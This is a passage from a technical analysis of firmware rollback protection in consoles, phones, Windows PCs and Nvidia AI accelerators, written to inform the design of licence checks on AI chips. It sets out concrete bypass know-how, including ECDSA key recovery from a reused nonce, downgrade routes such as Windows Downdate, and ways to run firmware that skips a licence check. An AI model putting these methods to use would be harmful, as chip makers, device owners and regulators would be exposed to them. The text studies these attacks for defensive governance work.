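DeBusschere and McCambridge report speculation that Sony provoked the later attacks by removing OtherOS, the feature that let owners install Linux. The PlayStation 3 had gone more than three years without a successful attack, perhaps because hobbyists who wanted Linux already had it. The timing partly supports this, but Hotz announced his attack while OtherOS was still available, so the removal can't explain the first break. It may explain why more people joined in afterwards. The hacking group fail0verflow,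 which found the most serious flaw, used it to make installing Linux possible again. A governance feature that removes something owners already use could also create opponents, including skilled people who would otherwise have had no reason to attack the chip.

### Weak rollback protection and a lost key

Sony's console had little protection against downgrades. It kept a signed revocation list in flash memory, and the operating system stopped the start-up process if it found a component on the list. Benadjila and Renard point out that nothing in the hardware recorded which list was current, so the console could not detect a replay of old flash contents. The check also ran only after most of the boot software had started, and two of the earliest boot loaders could not be updated or revoked.

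In August 2010 a company began selling PS Jailbreak, a $100 to $130 USB device that let PlayStation 3 owners run copied games. It exploited an error in how the console handled USB devices, and part of the attack was to pose as the repair tool Sony's technicians used. Sony fixed the error within three weeks, in firmware version 3.42. DeBusschere and McCambridge write that Sony later tried to prevent downgrades, but that hobbyists found ways to downgrade from any version available at the time.

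By then the version number mattered much less. In December 2010, fail0verflow showed at a conference in Berlin that Sony had made an elementary mistake in signing its software. Sony's signature method, ECDSA, needs a fresh random number for each signature, but Sony had used the same number every time.

The mathematics shows why this is fatal. Let *h* be the hash of a piece of software, *d* the secret signing key and *k* the random number. A signature consists of two values, *r*, which depends only on *k*, and

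*t* = (*h* + *r* · *d*) / *k*,

with all arithmetic done modulo a fixed public number. One signature does not reveal *d*, because *k* is also unknown. But two signatures made with the same *k* have the same *r*, and subtracting one from the other removes *d*:

*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*t*₁ − *t*₂).

Everything on the right is public. Once *k* is known, so is the key:

*d* = (*t*₁ · *k* − *h*₁) / *r*.

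Hotz published one of the secret keys in early January 2011. From then on, anyone could sign software that a PlayStation 3 would accept as Sony's own, and even a perfect fuse counter would not have blocked such software.

Sony could not simply revoke the key, because software it had already sold was signed with it and the matching public key was built into a boot loader that Sony could not update. Sony tried to block modified software in its next release, 3.56, but hackers got around this within a day. Version 3.60 was more effective because it stopped owners from installing modified firmware through the normal update process. Sony also shipped new consoles with a new boot loader. As of October 2024, owners could still install modified firmware on any PlayStation 3 that had left the factory with version 3.56 or earlier, whichever official version it was running.

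Sony sued both Hotz and fail0verflow in January 2011. Hotz settled at the end of March and agreed to a permanent court order barring him from further work of this kind on Sony's products. The settlement applied only to him, and the key remained in circulation.

### Sorting the failures by cause

The console failures differ in how much the maker could do for machines it had already sold:

| Cause | Example | Repair for consoles already sold |
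|---|---|---|
| The comparison leaked information | Xbox 360 authentication code, 2007 | New boot loader, with fuses to block the old one |
| A service route skipped the check | Xbox 360 factory mode, 2009 | The same |
| A service route let owners replace the check | Switch recovery mode, 2018 | None, because the flaw was in the boot ROM |
| A fault bypassed the check | Xbox 360 reset pulse, 2011 | Partial and short-lived |
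| The maker lost its signing key | PlayStation 3, 2010 | Obstacles to installing modified software |

The attackers in these cases targeted the code that read the fuses, the record that the code compared with them, or the signature checked before either. None of them reset a fuse. Microsoft recovered from the first two failures because the flawed code was in an updatable boot loader that had its own fuse counter. A chip maker that used its only counter for the main firmware would have no comparable way to retire a flawed loader.

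Three of the attacks used a tool or mode meant for factories or repair shops, counting the fake repair tool in PS Jailbreak. Manufacturers can't easily omit these features, because they have to test unfinished chips and revive dead ones. They can blow fuses to disable a factory mode permanently before selling a chip. But a repair mode has to remain available, so the code that handles incoming data before the signature and version checks needs especially careful review.

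Xbox 360 attackers had to downgrade to one of the two releases with the hypervisor flaw and then exploit it, because every official release checked signatures. An AI chip owner trying to escape a licence check would need only the downgrade, since any firmware released before the check was added would work.

### Online access as pressure to update

Fuses stopped owners from downgrading, but console makers relied mainly on their online services to get owners to install updates. Microsoft let only consoles with the latest system software connect to Xbox Live, and Sony did much the same with the PlayStation Network. DeBusschere and McCambridge consider the internet the most effective protection either company had, because it delivered fixes quickly and made hackers choose between a modified console and playing online. Connected consoles received the fix for the 2006 hypervisor flaw over the internet.

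Console makers also used games to get updates onto offline consoles. Xbox 360 discs could carry system updates, and some new PlayStation 3 games would not run until the console was updated. Owners who never connected to the internet therefore still had to update to keep playing new games. A maker of AI chips could similarly make new drivers and software libraries require recent firmware, though an owner with a working set of older software could keep using it.

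Unlike the update requirement, bans punished owners for modifying a console even if its software was current. Pavlacka (2009), in *Xbox 360 Fully Hacked for Homebrew*, wrote that Microsoft had recently banned as many as a million consoles, according to some reports, when Xbox Live had 20 million members. The owners of the banned consoles had altered the disc drive's firmware to play copied games and had not necessarily downgraded anything. A ban applied to the console, so creating a new user account didn't lift it. The console proved its identity to Xbox Live with certificates and private keys encrypted under the secret key in its processor.

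Nobody has measured how many owners updated because of these rules and how many would have done so anyway. The rules clearly gave no reason to update to people who didn't play online, including many of the hobbyists who wanted Linux. Some owners played online and still ran unsigned software. DeBusschere and McCambridge note that certain hardware modifications could be switched off, so that a console started normally, passed Microsoft's checks and went online, and then ran unsigned software after the next restart. An AI chip's operator could similarly mislead a regulator that asks for a monthly attestation report, because the report covers only the firmware running when the chip signs it.

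## Phones and PCs: firmware and software the counters did not cover

Console attackers had to defeat a version check or run their code before it. Attackers on many phones and PCs don't need to do either, because the version check works but doesn't cover some important code. For example, Android's rollback index can stop an old operating system from starting, but it doesn't apply to the security programs that a phone loads after startup.

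### Trusted applications on Android phones

Most Android phones divide their processor into an ordinary side, which runs Android, and a protected side with its own small operating system. The protected side runs trusted applications for tasks such as checking PINs, matching fingerprints, approving payments and decrypting films. Even someone with full control of Android should not be able to read or alter these applications.

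The phone stores these applications as ordinary files on the Android side. When it needs one, Android passes the file to a loader on the protected side, which checks the manufacturer's signature. As with firmware, a valid signature doesn't rule out old versions, so the loader also needs a minimum version for each application. OP-TEE, an operating system for the protected side, can keep these minimums in the replay-protected partition of the phone's storage.

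*Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) examined how well phone makers used such checks. The study covered 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models from five companies that together had more than 65% of the Android market. The images contained 35,541 copies of 293 different trusted applications.

If an application's format includes a version counter, the file's header contains its value. The researchers put each phone's firmware releases in order and recorded when the counters rose. They also collected 37 publicly known flaws from conference talks, blogs and manufacturers' security bulletins, and marked the copies that contained them. If a counter had not risen since the flawed copy, they classified that copy as still loadable.

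| Company | Phone models | Firmware images | Counter increases | Models that could still load an application with a known flaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Samsung | 22 | 738 | 190 | 16 |
| Xiaomi | 9 | 472 | 0 | 4 |
| Oppo | 9 | 56 | 0 | 5 |
| Vivo | 7 | 42 | 0 | 4 |
| Transsion | 4 | 22 | 0 | 0 |

Only Samsung ever raised a counter. Its 190 increases amount to about 0.5% of the copies examined, but that percentage understates how common the protection was, because the same application appears in many releases and most updates don't need an increase. The record for known flaws is a better measure. The researchers marked 2,582 copies as flawed and found only 22 applications in which a counter increase blocked a flawed version. When Samsung did raise a counter against a known flaw, it did so an average of 99 days after the flaw was published.

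The paper reports that 265 flawed applications can still be loaded on the newest firmware, but its figures for the separate groups of phones add up to 307. Its count of 29 affected models is consistent with the group figures. Transsion's count of zero is little evidence of how well its phones are protected, because the researchers found no publicly known flaws in its applications.

These totals come from reading the counters, so the team also tried loading old applications on four fully updated phones. A Samsung Galaxy S10 accepted seven flawed applications, a Galaxy S9 accepted five, and a Xiaomi Redmi 9A accepted nine. A Redmi Note 11 had no publicly known flaws to test, but it loaded every old application the team tried. The S10 refused an eighth application because Samsung had raised that application's counter, which it had not done for the other seven.

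Some of the old applications were no longer part of the phone's software. Xiaomi dropped one flawed application from the Note 11S in mid-2022, but the 2021 version had not been revoked, so the phone could still load it. The Redmi 9A loaded an application that was in another model's firmware but not in its own. A manufacturer that sets minimum versions only for the programs it currently ships on a device will miss both dropped applications and those from other models.

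### How the phone makers responded

Samsung told Busch and colleagues that it applied rollback prevention to models released after the Galaxy S22. It said it could not extend the protection to the phones they had reported because that would require a very large update that included internal infrastructure. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and the chip maker MediaTek had not replied by the time the paper appeared.

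Makkaveev (2022), in *Researching Xiaomi's TEE to get to Chinese money*, found that the file format for trusted applications on Xiaomi's MediaTek phones had no version field. He loaded an old payment application and extracted keys that sign payments by using a flaw that Xiaomi had already fixed in the current version. Xiaomi had known about the downgrade problem for some time and attributed it to a supplier. In August 2022, Makkaveev wrote that a fix was under way.

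*Not To Be Trusted*, a December 2025 conference talk by 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp, presented a similar attack on a fully updated Xiaomi phone. MediaTek had fixed the application they used, but the phone still accepted the old copy, and from there they took over the whole protected side. They said missing rollback protection was still widespread. Mao (2025), in *From S-EL0 to S-EL3, BeanPod TEE Exploitation*, dates his part of the work to the summer of 2024 and says newer Xiaomi phones have replaced BeanPod, the protected operating system he attacked, with MITEE.

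Starting with the Pixel 6, Google avoided the problem by no longer loading trusted applications separately. It ships them inside a signed firmware image, so nobody can swap in an old copy of just one. The tradeoff is that other companies can't supply trusted applications for the phone to load at run time.

### Windows Downdate

In August 2024, the security researcher Alon Leviev showed that an administrator could make Windows Update install old Windows files while the PC reported that it was fully up to date. SafeBreach's *Windows Downdate* (2024), his account of the work, describes the update process in five steps:

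1. The update program asks a more privileged Windows service to install a folder of files.
2. The service checks the folder's signatures and hashes.
3. It prepares the final files in a protected location.
4. It writes a list of actions, such as which file should replace which.
5. At the next restart, Windows carries out the list.

Windows trusted the list because the service had written it after the signature check. But an administrator could change the setting that specified which list to use, and Windows did not check the list again before acting on it. Leviev supplied his own list, which caused Windows to replace current files with older ones.

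Windows appeared current because it had gone through an update. Leviev also altered the program that carries out the list, so that later updates would appear to succeed without installing anything. He altered a repair tool as well, which would otherwise have found the changes. A regulator that checked the update status of a data centre's machines could get the same false result. An attestation report that measures the files that run is better evidence, but it has to cover all of them.

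Leviev then targeted virtualization-based security (VBS), which isolates secrets and security checks from the rest of Windows to protect them even if an attacker controls the Windows kernel. He downgraded three of its layers, including the hypervisor at the bottom, and found no version check in any of them. Microsoft had announced VBS in 2015, so the gap had existed for almost a decade.

Leviev also disabled VBS by replacing one of its files with an invalid one. Windows then started without VBS, even on PCs whose firmware locked the setting on. An optional flag stops Windows from starting in this case. According to SafeBreach's *An Update on Windows Downdate* (2024), Windows does not set this flag automatically, and Microsoft first documented it in September 2024. An AI chip with a licence check in a separate component would need to block startup by default when that component is damaged,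 or its owner could remove the check by damaging it.

### What Microsoft changed and what it left alone

Microsoft learned of the problem in February 2024. When Leviev presented his work that August, Microsoft offered administrators an optional policy that blocks outdated VBS files. It had no full fix ready because of "the complexity of blocking such a large quantity of files", according to SecurityWeek's *More Details Shared on Windows Downgrade Attacks After Microsoft Rolls Out Mitigations*. Microsoft completed its protections on July 8, 2025, seventeen months after learning of the problem, according to the entry for *CVE-2024-21302* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

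Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024), which the company has updated since, describes three protections:

- The optional policy relies on a lock in the PC's firmware, as Microsoft's earlier policy against BlackLotus did. The PC will not start without the current policy.
- A second policy is on by default and blocks old VBS files while it is loaded. It has no lock in the firmware, so an owner can still uninstall the update that contains it.
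- On some newer versions of Windows, the keys that VBS protects are usable only with the matching policy version. An attacker who restores both the old files and the old policy cannot unlock the data.

The third protection lets an owner roll back one Windows update without losing the keys, unless the optional policy is in use. It suits a company protecting secrets from an intruder, but an AI chip's owner may have no locked data to lose.

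SafeBreach reported in October 2024 that Microsoft had left the takeover of Windows Update unpatched. Microsoft did not count the takeover as a vulnerability because, in its view, an administrator who gains control of the kernel does not cross a security boundary. That month it did fix a related flaw that let a user with few privileges exploit a system restore performed by an administrator. Microsoft's position is defensible on a personal computer, where the administrator is usually the owner and already has wide powers. It is harder to defend on an AI server subject to a governance feature, because the administrator works for the likely attacker.

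Leviev used the remaining route to replace a single library in an up-to-date Windows 11 with an old copy that had a flaw allowing unsigned drivers to load. The attack doesn't work while VBS is running, because VBS then does the relevant check in a different library, but an administrator can turn VBS off in the default configuration. Microsoft's *Expanding memory integrity protection across Windows devices* (2026) said that updates from October 2026 would start turning on a driver protection called memory integrity on more PCs, and VBS with it on some. That gives more PCs the VBS check, but it doesn't add a version check to every Windows file.

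### When each part is valid but the combination is not

Leviev's modified Windows 11 combined old and new parts in a way that Microsoft had never released. Such parts can be incompatible, which accidentally makes downgrades harder. To downgrade the kernel inside VBS, for example, Leviev also had to downgrade other files that it depended on, though the library could be downgraded without such changes.

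A mixture of firmware versions can be unsafe even if every part in it has no flaws. Suppose an AI chip has a boot loader, a controller and a scheduler that starts computing jobs, each with its own signature and version number. In the first release, the scheduler checks the licence before each job. In the second, the manufacturer moves that check from the scheduler to the controller. A chip that runs the old controller with the new scheduler would start jobs without checking the licence.

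| | Boot loader | Controller | Scheduler | Where is the licence check? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| First release | 1 | 1 | 1 | Scheduler |
| Second release | 2 | 2 | 2 | Controller |
| Owner's mixture | 2 | 1 | 2 | Nowhere |

Both releases enforce the licence, but the second moves the check from the scheduler to the controller. The owner's mixture combines the old controller with the new scheduler, so it doesn't enforce the licence. The chip accepts all three files if its minimum is still 1 for every part. Ban's rule would allow the minimum to stay at 1 because the second release doesn't fix a flaw.

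With *n* parts, let *cᵢ* be the newest version of part *i* and *mᵢ* its minimum. If every version in between exists, the chip will accept

(*c*₁ − *m*₁ + 1) × (*c*₂ − *m*₂ + 1) × … × (*cₙ* − *mₙ* + 1)

combinations. For the chip above, that is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the manufacturer released only two of them. After ten releases with no increase in the minimums, there would be 1,000 possible combinations, 990 of them never released.

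The manufacturer could close this gap by raising the controller's minimum to 2. But it would have to notice the problem first, and the change would also block the first release, whose licence check works. Separate minimums rule out every mixture of versions only when each minimum equals the newest version, and then the owner can't go back to any earlier version.

A signed manifest is more precise. It lists the hashes of the three files in a release, and the chip starts only a set that matches one manifest completely. The chip therefore accepts either release but rejects a mixture of the two. It also rejects programs that the manufacturer has dropped and files from other models, because the manifest doesn't list them. Like the configuration file on Nvidia's DRIVE, the manifest needs a minimum version of its own. The chip also has to apply the manifest to code loaded after start-up, such as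 the phones' trusted applications.

However, changing one part requires a new manifest for the whole set. Busch and colleagues explain that phone makers generally want a separate counter for each trusted application because different companies develop the applications and update them at different times. AI servers present a similar difficulty because they have several firmware parts that may come from different suppliers. Someone would have to test and sign the combinations, and a regulator would need to know who was responsible for doing so.

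### Why manufacturers fix a flaw without raising the security version

Raising the security version takes only a small change to a signed file, yet four of the five phone companies never did it. Manufacturers rarely explain such decisions, but the cases above suggest several reasons.

A manufacturer with a limited supply of fuses has reason to save counter steps for serious flaws. A chip with ten separately versioned parts, 32 steps for each and three fuses per step would need 10 × 32 × 3 = 960 fuses for its counters. Fuse limits can't explain most of the phone results, however, because trusted applications generally keep their minimum versions in rewritable secure storage. On the Xiaomi phones that used BeanPod, the file format had no place for a version number, so the company couldn't have raised one without changing the format.

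Coordination is probably a bigger obstacle. Fourteen of MediaTek's trusted applications appear on phones from Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi, so several companies have to apply the same fix across many models. Samsung was inconsistent even within its own range. In response to a serious flaw in an application for protected video, it raised the counter on the Galaxy A10 but not on the S10, A40 or S20, which used the same code.

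Because of that inconsistency, an attacker who sees a counter go up between firmware releases can guess that the previous version had a serious flaw, then look for the same flaw on models whose counter has not moved. Busch and colleagues therefore recommend fixing every affected product and raising its counter before publishing the flaw. On the Galaxy S21 and S22, Samsung began raising counters with every other firmware update, which makes each increase less revealing but would soon use up the fuses on a chip that has only 32.

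Manufacturers also worry about leaving devices unable to start. Google left the counters unused on older phones so that owners could install any earlier firmware. Microsoft warns that a PC with its optional VBS policy may get stuck restarting if the owner tries to return to an earlier version of Windows. The manufacturer handles the support calls from such failures, while leaving an old version usable mostly harms whoever is attacked later.

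Buyers rarely notice the omission, because security bulletins normally list the flaws fixed but don't include whether the old version still runs. Busch and colleagues suggest that bulletins should also list counter increases. They published their data and built tools that can track the counters in new phone firmware without the manufacturers' help. A regulator could monitor AI chips in the same way if it had every signed release and could read the version numbers in each one.

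## Rollback protection in current AI accelerators

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have rollback protection, but Nvidia publishes little about how it works or which firmware it covers. The product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in card version of the H100 GPU, covers the subject in one sentence (Nvidia, 2024). Before the GPU can start from its firmware ROM, a separate security chip called the CEC checks the ROM's contents using "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". The CEC also supports remote attestation and lets an administrator update the firmware without going through the server's operating system.

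By that description, an H100 NVL should refuse an old ROM image even if the signature is genuine. Nvidia does not say in the brief where the CEC stores its minimum version, how many times the minimum can be raised, or whether Nvidia has ever raised it. If the minimum has never been raised, a card would still start every release Nvidia has signed for it, even with working rollback protection. Several phone makers never raised the counters for their trusted applications.

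### One root of trust outside the GPU and one inside

The GPU itself also checks firmware versions. During a CEC shortage, Nvidia began selling six cards from its older Ampere generation, including the A100, both with and without the CEC. In a notice to customers, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, Nvidia explained that the GPU has its own root of trust. Cards without the CEC therefore keep secure boot and firmware rollback protection but lose attestation and key revocation.

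Such a card can reject old firmware but cannot prove to a verifier which firmware it runs. If someone stole one of Nvidia's signing keys, Nvidia could not make the card reject that key. The two kinds of card have the same product name but different part numbers, so a regulator with a register of A100s would need the part numbers to know how many could respond to an attestation request.

The external chip also has its own firmware, which owners have to keep up to date. Dell's Korean-language support article *PowerEdge XE8640 GPU ERoT 업데이트 실패* describes an update for the H100's chip that fails when the server has Secure Boot switched on, because Linux then blocks the direct hardware access that the installer needs. Dell tells owners to switch Secure Boot off, update the chip and switch Secure Boot on again. A rule that servers must never run without Secure Boot would stop these owners from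 updating the chip this way.

### How a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts

The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and Blackwell is the next one. Developers of Nova, an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs, describe how both start in the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*:

1. When the GPU gets power, a small security processor inside it, the FSP, starts from code fixed in ROM.
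2. The driver waits until the FSP has finished its own secure boot. It then sends the FSP the location of a loader called the FMC, together with a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP verifies the loader and starts it.
4. The loader verifies and starts GSP-RM, the main firmware that runs on the GPU's system processor.

Because the public key arrives with the signature, the FSP must also confirm that the key belongs to Nvidia. Otherwise an owner could sign a loader with their own key. The Linux developers don't mention this step or a version check in their description. They wrote a simplified account for people working on the driver, so the omission is only weak evidence that no version check exists.

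The driver supplies the loader each time the GPU starts, and GSP-RM also comes with the driver. An owner could therefore try to downgrade GSP-RM by installing an old driver, without changing the ROM that the CEC protects. If Nvidia put a licence check in GSP-RM, rollback protection for the ROM would not be enough to stop an owner from removing the check this way. The FSP would also need to enforce a minimum version of the loader, and the loader would need to enforce a minimum version of GSP-RM. A certificate hold would not stop the old driver from running.

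The FSP also lets software change certain settings without a firmware update. These settings, which the developers call knobs, include error correction and the confidential-computing mode. The GPU applies the stored values at later starts. If Nvidia built a governance feature as a knob, an owner with permission to change it could switch the feature off while running the newest firmware, and a version counter would not detect this.

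### What the driver code shows about fuses

On Ampere GPUs, the driver does more of the start-up work, so its source code reveals a fuse check. These GPUs contain small controllers called Falcon cores. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, the GPU's hardware verifies the signature on the most trusted Falcon firmware before running it. One piece of that firmware, FWSEC, comes from the GPU's VBIOS. The code in the Linux kernel's *fwsec.rs* prepares it as follows:

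1. Read which fuse versions the firmware has signatures for.
2. Read the fuse version that the GPU holds for this firmware.
3. If the firmware has no signature for that fuse version, stop with an error.
4. Otherwise, copy the matching signature into the firmware and have the GPU load it.

A row of bits in the firmware shows which fuse versions it has signatures for. The bits are numbered from zero at the right, so 0110 means that it has signatures for versions 1 and 2. A GPU at fuse version 2 gets the signature for that version. If Nvidia raises the GPU to version 3, the driver checks the next bit to the left, finds a 0 and stops. Newer firmware marked 1100 would start on GPUs at version 2 or 3, so Nvidia could ship one image to owners whether or not their GPUs have been raised to version 3.

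This rule requires firmware to have a separate signature for each fuse version it may run on, whereas the usual test is whether the image's security version is at least the stored minimum. Only Nvidia can make these signatures, so the owner of an old image cannot add one for a later fuse version.

The driver's check gives no protection by itself. Nova is open source, so an owner could delete the check and give the GPU a signature made for another fuse version. But there would be little reason to match signatures to fuses so carefully unless the GPU rejected a mismatch, so the hardware probably makes its own comparison.

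Another Nova file, Debian's *ga102.rs*, shows that the GPU has a separate fuse version for each piece of firmware on each internal engine, so Nvidia can block old versions of one piece without affecting the others. The file is named after GA102, the Ampere chip in the A40 and A10. Both cards appear in Nvidia's notice about the missing CEC chips, and the fuse versions are consistent with Nvidia's assurance that these cards keep rollback protection.

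On Hopper and Blackwell, the driver sends a single signature, which the FSP accepts or rejects. Any comparison with fuses happens inside the GPU, so outsiders cannot see it by reading the driver's source code. This newer design is better for security because it gives the owner's software less to do.

### The firmware in an AI server

A GPU's firmware is a small part of what runs in an AI server. For the DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia (2025) lists firmware versions for more than 20 parts, including power supplies and solid-state drives. A governance feature is more likely to depend on the parts in this table.

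| Firmware | What it does | Published version control |
|---|---|---|
| GPU ROM (VBIOS) | Starts the GPU | Rollback protection on the H100 NVL, with no minimum given |
| FMC loader and GSP-RM | Run the GPU once the driver loads them | Signature checks in the Linux documentation, with no version check described |
| External root of trust (ERoT) | Checks the firmware of other parts | A current version in the update guides, with no minimum given |
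| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators manage the server remotely | A minimum security version on the GB200 switch tray |
| NVSwitch | Connects the GPUs to one another | A minimum security version on the GB200 switch tray |
| ConnectX-8 network card | Connects the server to others | No supported downgrade below 40.45.1020 |
| HGX Hopper package | Updates the GPUs and the parts around them | With confidential computing, no supported return from 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier |

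The clearest example of a minimum version is on the switch tray for the GB200, a rack-scale system with Blackwell GPUs. The tray holds the NVSwitch chips that link the GPUs. Nvidia's user manual for the tray's management controller describes separate ERoTs for the controller, the processor, a reprogrammable chip and each of two NVSwitches. An administrator can read the MinimumSecurityVersion from each ERoT, which is "the lowest possible security version which can be installed" on the part that ERoT protects.

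The manual also describes an action that raises this minimum and another that revokes signing keys. In its sample output, the management controller's minimum is 1, but 57 of its 64 key positions are on the revoked list. Revoking keys could block old firmware even where the minimum is still low, provided Nvidia had signed that firmware with those keys.

Nvidia does not specify in the manual whether the minimum is stored in fuses or what authorization the ERoT requires before raising it. If an administrator's password were enough, an intruder who obtained it could disable the tray by raising the minimum too high. The tray covered in the manual contains no GPUs, so the manual does not establish that an administrator can read the same value from a GPU.

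After an ERoT update is installed on the B200, it takes effect only once an administrator cuts all power to the server, by unplugging every power supply or using a remotely controlled power unit. Until then, the old firmware keeps running. A regulator that set a deadline for installing such an update would also have to set one for activating it.

Owners also receive firmware for different components in separate files. Nvidia's 2026 release notes for the GB200 put GPU and ERoT firmware in one bundle and list the network card's firmware with the host software. A governance feature that depended on both GPU and network card firmware would therefore need protection against mixtures of old and new versions.

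### The HGX Hopper limit at version 1.8.0

HGX is the board of GPUs, switches and supporting chips that Nvidia supplies to other server makers. Nvidia releases the board's firmware as a numbered package. In the notes to its compatibility table for Secure AI, its confidential-computing offering, Nvidia warns that if an owner is using Secure AI with HGX Hopper package 1.8.0 or later, rolling back to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported".

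That wording could describe a fuse counter, but it could equally mean that Nvidia has not tested the downgrade and will not help if it fails. The condition about Secure AI is evidence against a counter, because a counter would normally block old firmware whether or not the owner used confidential computing. But the warning appears in a table about Secure AI, so Nvidia may have mentioned Secure AI only for that reason, and the published evidence does not settle which reading is correct.

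The package number is a poor guide to the GPU's firmware version, because it can rise without any change to that firmware. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* gives the July 2026 inventory for package 1.9.0, and *Version 25.12.2* gives the earlier inventory for package 1.8.1. Both list the same H100 firmware (96.00.DA.00.0C) and the same ERoT firmware (00.02.0192). On the GPU tray, only the management controller's firmware differs.

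A counter would check the security version of one component, not the package number 1.8.0. Testing whether a counter causes the limit would require reading each component's stored minimum and its security versions in packages 1.7.1 and 1.8.0. If any component in 1.7.1 were below its stored minimum, that would confirm that a counter blocks the downgrade. If none were, the limit would have another cause, such as stored settings that the old firmware cannot read.

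Two earlier packages show why Nvidia might want such a limit and why owners might object. In March 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council warned of two flaws in HGX Hopper packages 1.3.0 to 1.5.0, both fixed in 1.6.0. The more serious one let someone with administrator access to the server's management controller take control of the separate controller on the HGX board. The other let a customer with access to a GPU disrupt the service.

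A server's owner already has administrator access. If the HGX controller enforced a governance feature, the owner could downgrade to package 1.5.0 and use the more serious flaw to take over the controller. To prevent this, Nvidia would need to set a minimum version that excludes 1.5.0.

But with 1.6.0 in Protected PCIe, one of Nvidia's confidential-computing modes, a GPU might "fall off the bus" during start-up, meaning that the server could no longer communicate with it. Nvidia advises owners who use this mode to install 1.7.0. An owner who ran into the problem before 1.7.0 came out would have wanted to return to 1.5.0 despite its flaws. If Nvidia had raised the minimum version when it released the security fixes, that owner would have had to stop using Protected PCIe or wait for 1.7.0.

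### The ConnectX-8 limit and the network card's fuses

The ConnectX-8 is a network card for AI servers. In the entry for version 40.45.1020 of the *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes*, Nvidia, as with HGX, calls a downgrade to any earlier version "not supported" and gives no reason.

Some Nvidia network cards do have a fuse counter. Nvidia's firmware tools documentation describes a query that returns the security version in the card's fuses, the security version of the firmware in flash memory, and when the start-up code will raise the fuse version to match the firmware. Nvidia does not connect this counter with the limit at 40.45.1020.

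An owner could check whether the version counter explains the downgrade limit without risking a failed downgrade, because the same tool reads the security version from a firmware file. If the last release before 40.45.1020 had security version 2, while 40.45.1020 and the card's fuses were at 3, the counter would block the older release. If both releases and the fuses were at 2, the counter could not be the cause of the limit.

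ConnectX cards can also block versions by listing them as forbidden. According to Nvidia's *Secure Firmware Update*, cards with secure firmware, starting with the ConnectX-4, check each new image before activating it. The installed firmware verifies the signature, confirms that the image is for the right model and has the secure-update feature, and checks its version against the list. It also disables the commands that would let software write directly to the card's flash memory.

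The forbidden list applies only when the owner installs firmware through the card, so someone who connected equipment directly to the flash chip could write a forbidden image without passing that check. At the next start, the image would still have to pass secure boot and any comparison with the fuse counter.

Nvidia also makes debug firmware for particular data centres and laboratories. A network card accepts this firmware only after receiving a signed token that lists the network addresses of the cards allowed to use it. This is a sensible limit, because the owner cannot use the token on other cards. If network cards enforced a governance feature, a regulator would still need to know who had received tokens and whether the debug firmware included the feature.

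The limit at 40.45.1020 still allows some downgrades. Version 40.47.1026 moved the card's start-up code from Microsoft's 2011 certificate to its 2023 certificate. With Secure Boot on, a server that does not trust the newer certificate will not load that code. Owners are supposed to update the server's list of trusted certificates, but an owner who needed time to do so could return to 40.46.1006, which is above the limit.

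### Nvidia's procedure for forcing a downgrade

Nvidia also documents how administrators can deliberately install older firmware. In *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade*, part of its documentation for DGX servers, the administrator sets a "ForceUpdate" flag on the server's management controller, installs the chosen package, then clears the flag. Nvidia's *Supplemental Firmware Update Examples* shows the same option for the GH200 and GB200, applied to either one component or a whole tray.

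Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* still included the procedure in July 2026, after package 1.8.0 had introduced the HGX limit. The instructions do not mention that limit or any counter.

The flag and a counter act at different points. An old image may have to pass three checks before it can run:

1. The update software compares the offered version with the installed one and may decline to replace newer firmware.
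2. The ERoT validates the image in a temporary storage area. Nvidia's switch manual describes this step for the GB200 switch tray.
3. At the next start, the ERoT or the boot ROM verifies the signature and compares the security version with the stored minimum.

The update software's check prevents accidents, such as an administrator choosing the wrong file, so letting the administrator override it makes sense. But a boot-time counter has to block the old version even when the administrator wants it, which means the security chip must ignore override requests.

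Nvidia describes ForceUpdate as a flag on the management controller and does not suggest that it changes the ERoT's checks or the version comparison at start-up. If the old image meets the stored minimum, the forced downgrade should succeed. Otherwise, the flag may get the image past the update software, but the ERoT or boot ROM should still reject it if the version counter is working. No flag can lower a minimum stored in fuses.

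Nvidia's published examples do not test this. The examples for the GH200 and GB200 "downgrade" the main processor's start-up firmware with the same file they use to update it, and they do not include the result. A useful test would start with two releases with known security versions, raise the stored minimum to match the newer one, and then force the older one. The test would be best run on a spare machine, because the server could be left without working firmware if the older release is refused at start-up.

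Nvidia's standard downgrade procedure suggests that the company often leaves earlier releases usable, since the procedure would otherwise have little purpose. If Nvidia added a licence check in a new release without raising the minimum version, an owner could remove the check by following Nvidia's own downgrade instructions, without finding a flaw or opening the server.

### Accelerators from other companies

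AMD's Instinct GPUs, Google's TPUs and Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend chips have their own start-up code, so their limits cannot be inferred from Nvidia's. AMD's and Google's commitments to the Caliptra root of trust may eventually make comparison easier, but they do not establish which accelerator models include Caliptra or whether the maker has left its rollback check on. A regulator could find that out from an attestation report produced by the accelerator.

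## Using downgrade prevention to keep a governance feature in place

Owners have the strongest reason to go back to old firmware when the new firmware takes something away from them. Licensing would take away a lot, because a chip without a licence stops computing. For his version, Offline Licensing, Petrie started from ideas in reports by CNAS and the research organisation RAND, and looked for the simplest design that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update.

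A licence in this design is a small file that a regulator signs. It contains the identity number of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. After secure boot, the chip uses it as follows:

1. It looks in its storage for a licence with its own identity number.
2. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
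3. It checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. It records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. It counts the meter down as it runs. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

Because the chip counts its own cycles, it doesn't need a trusted clock.

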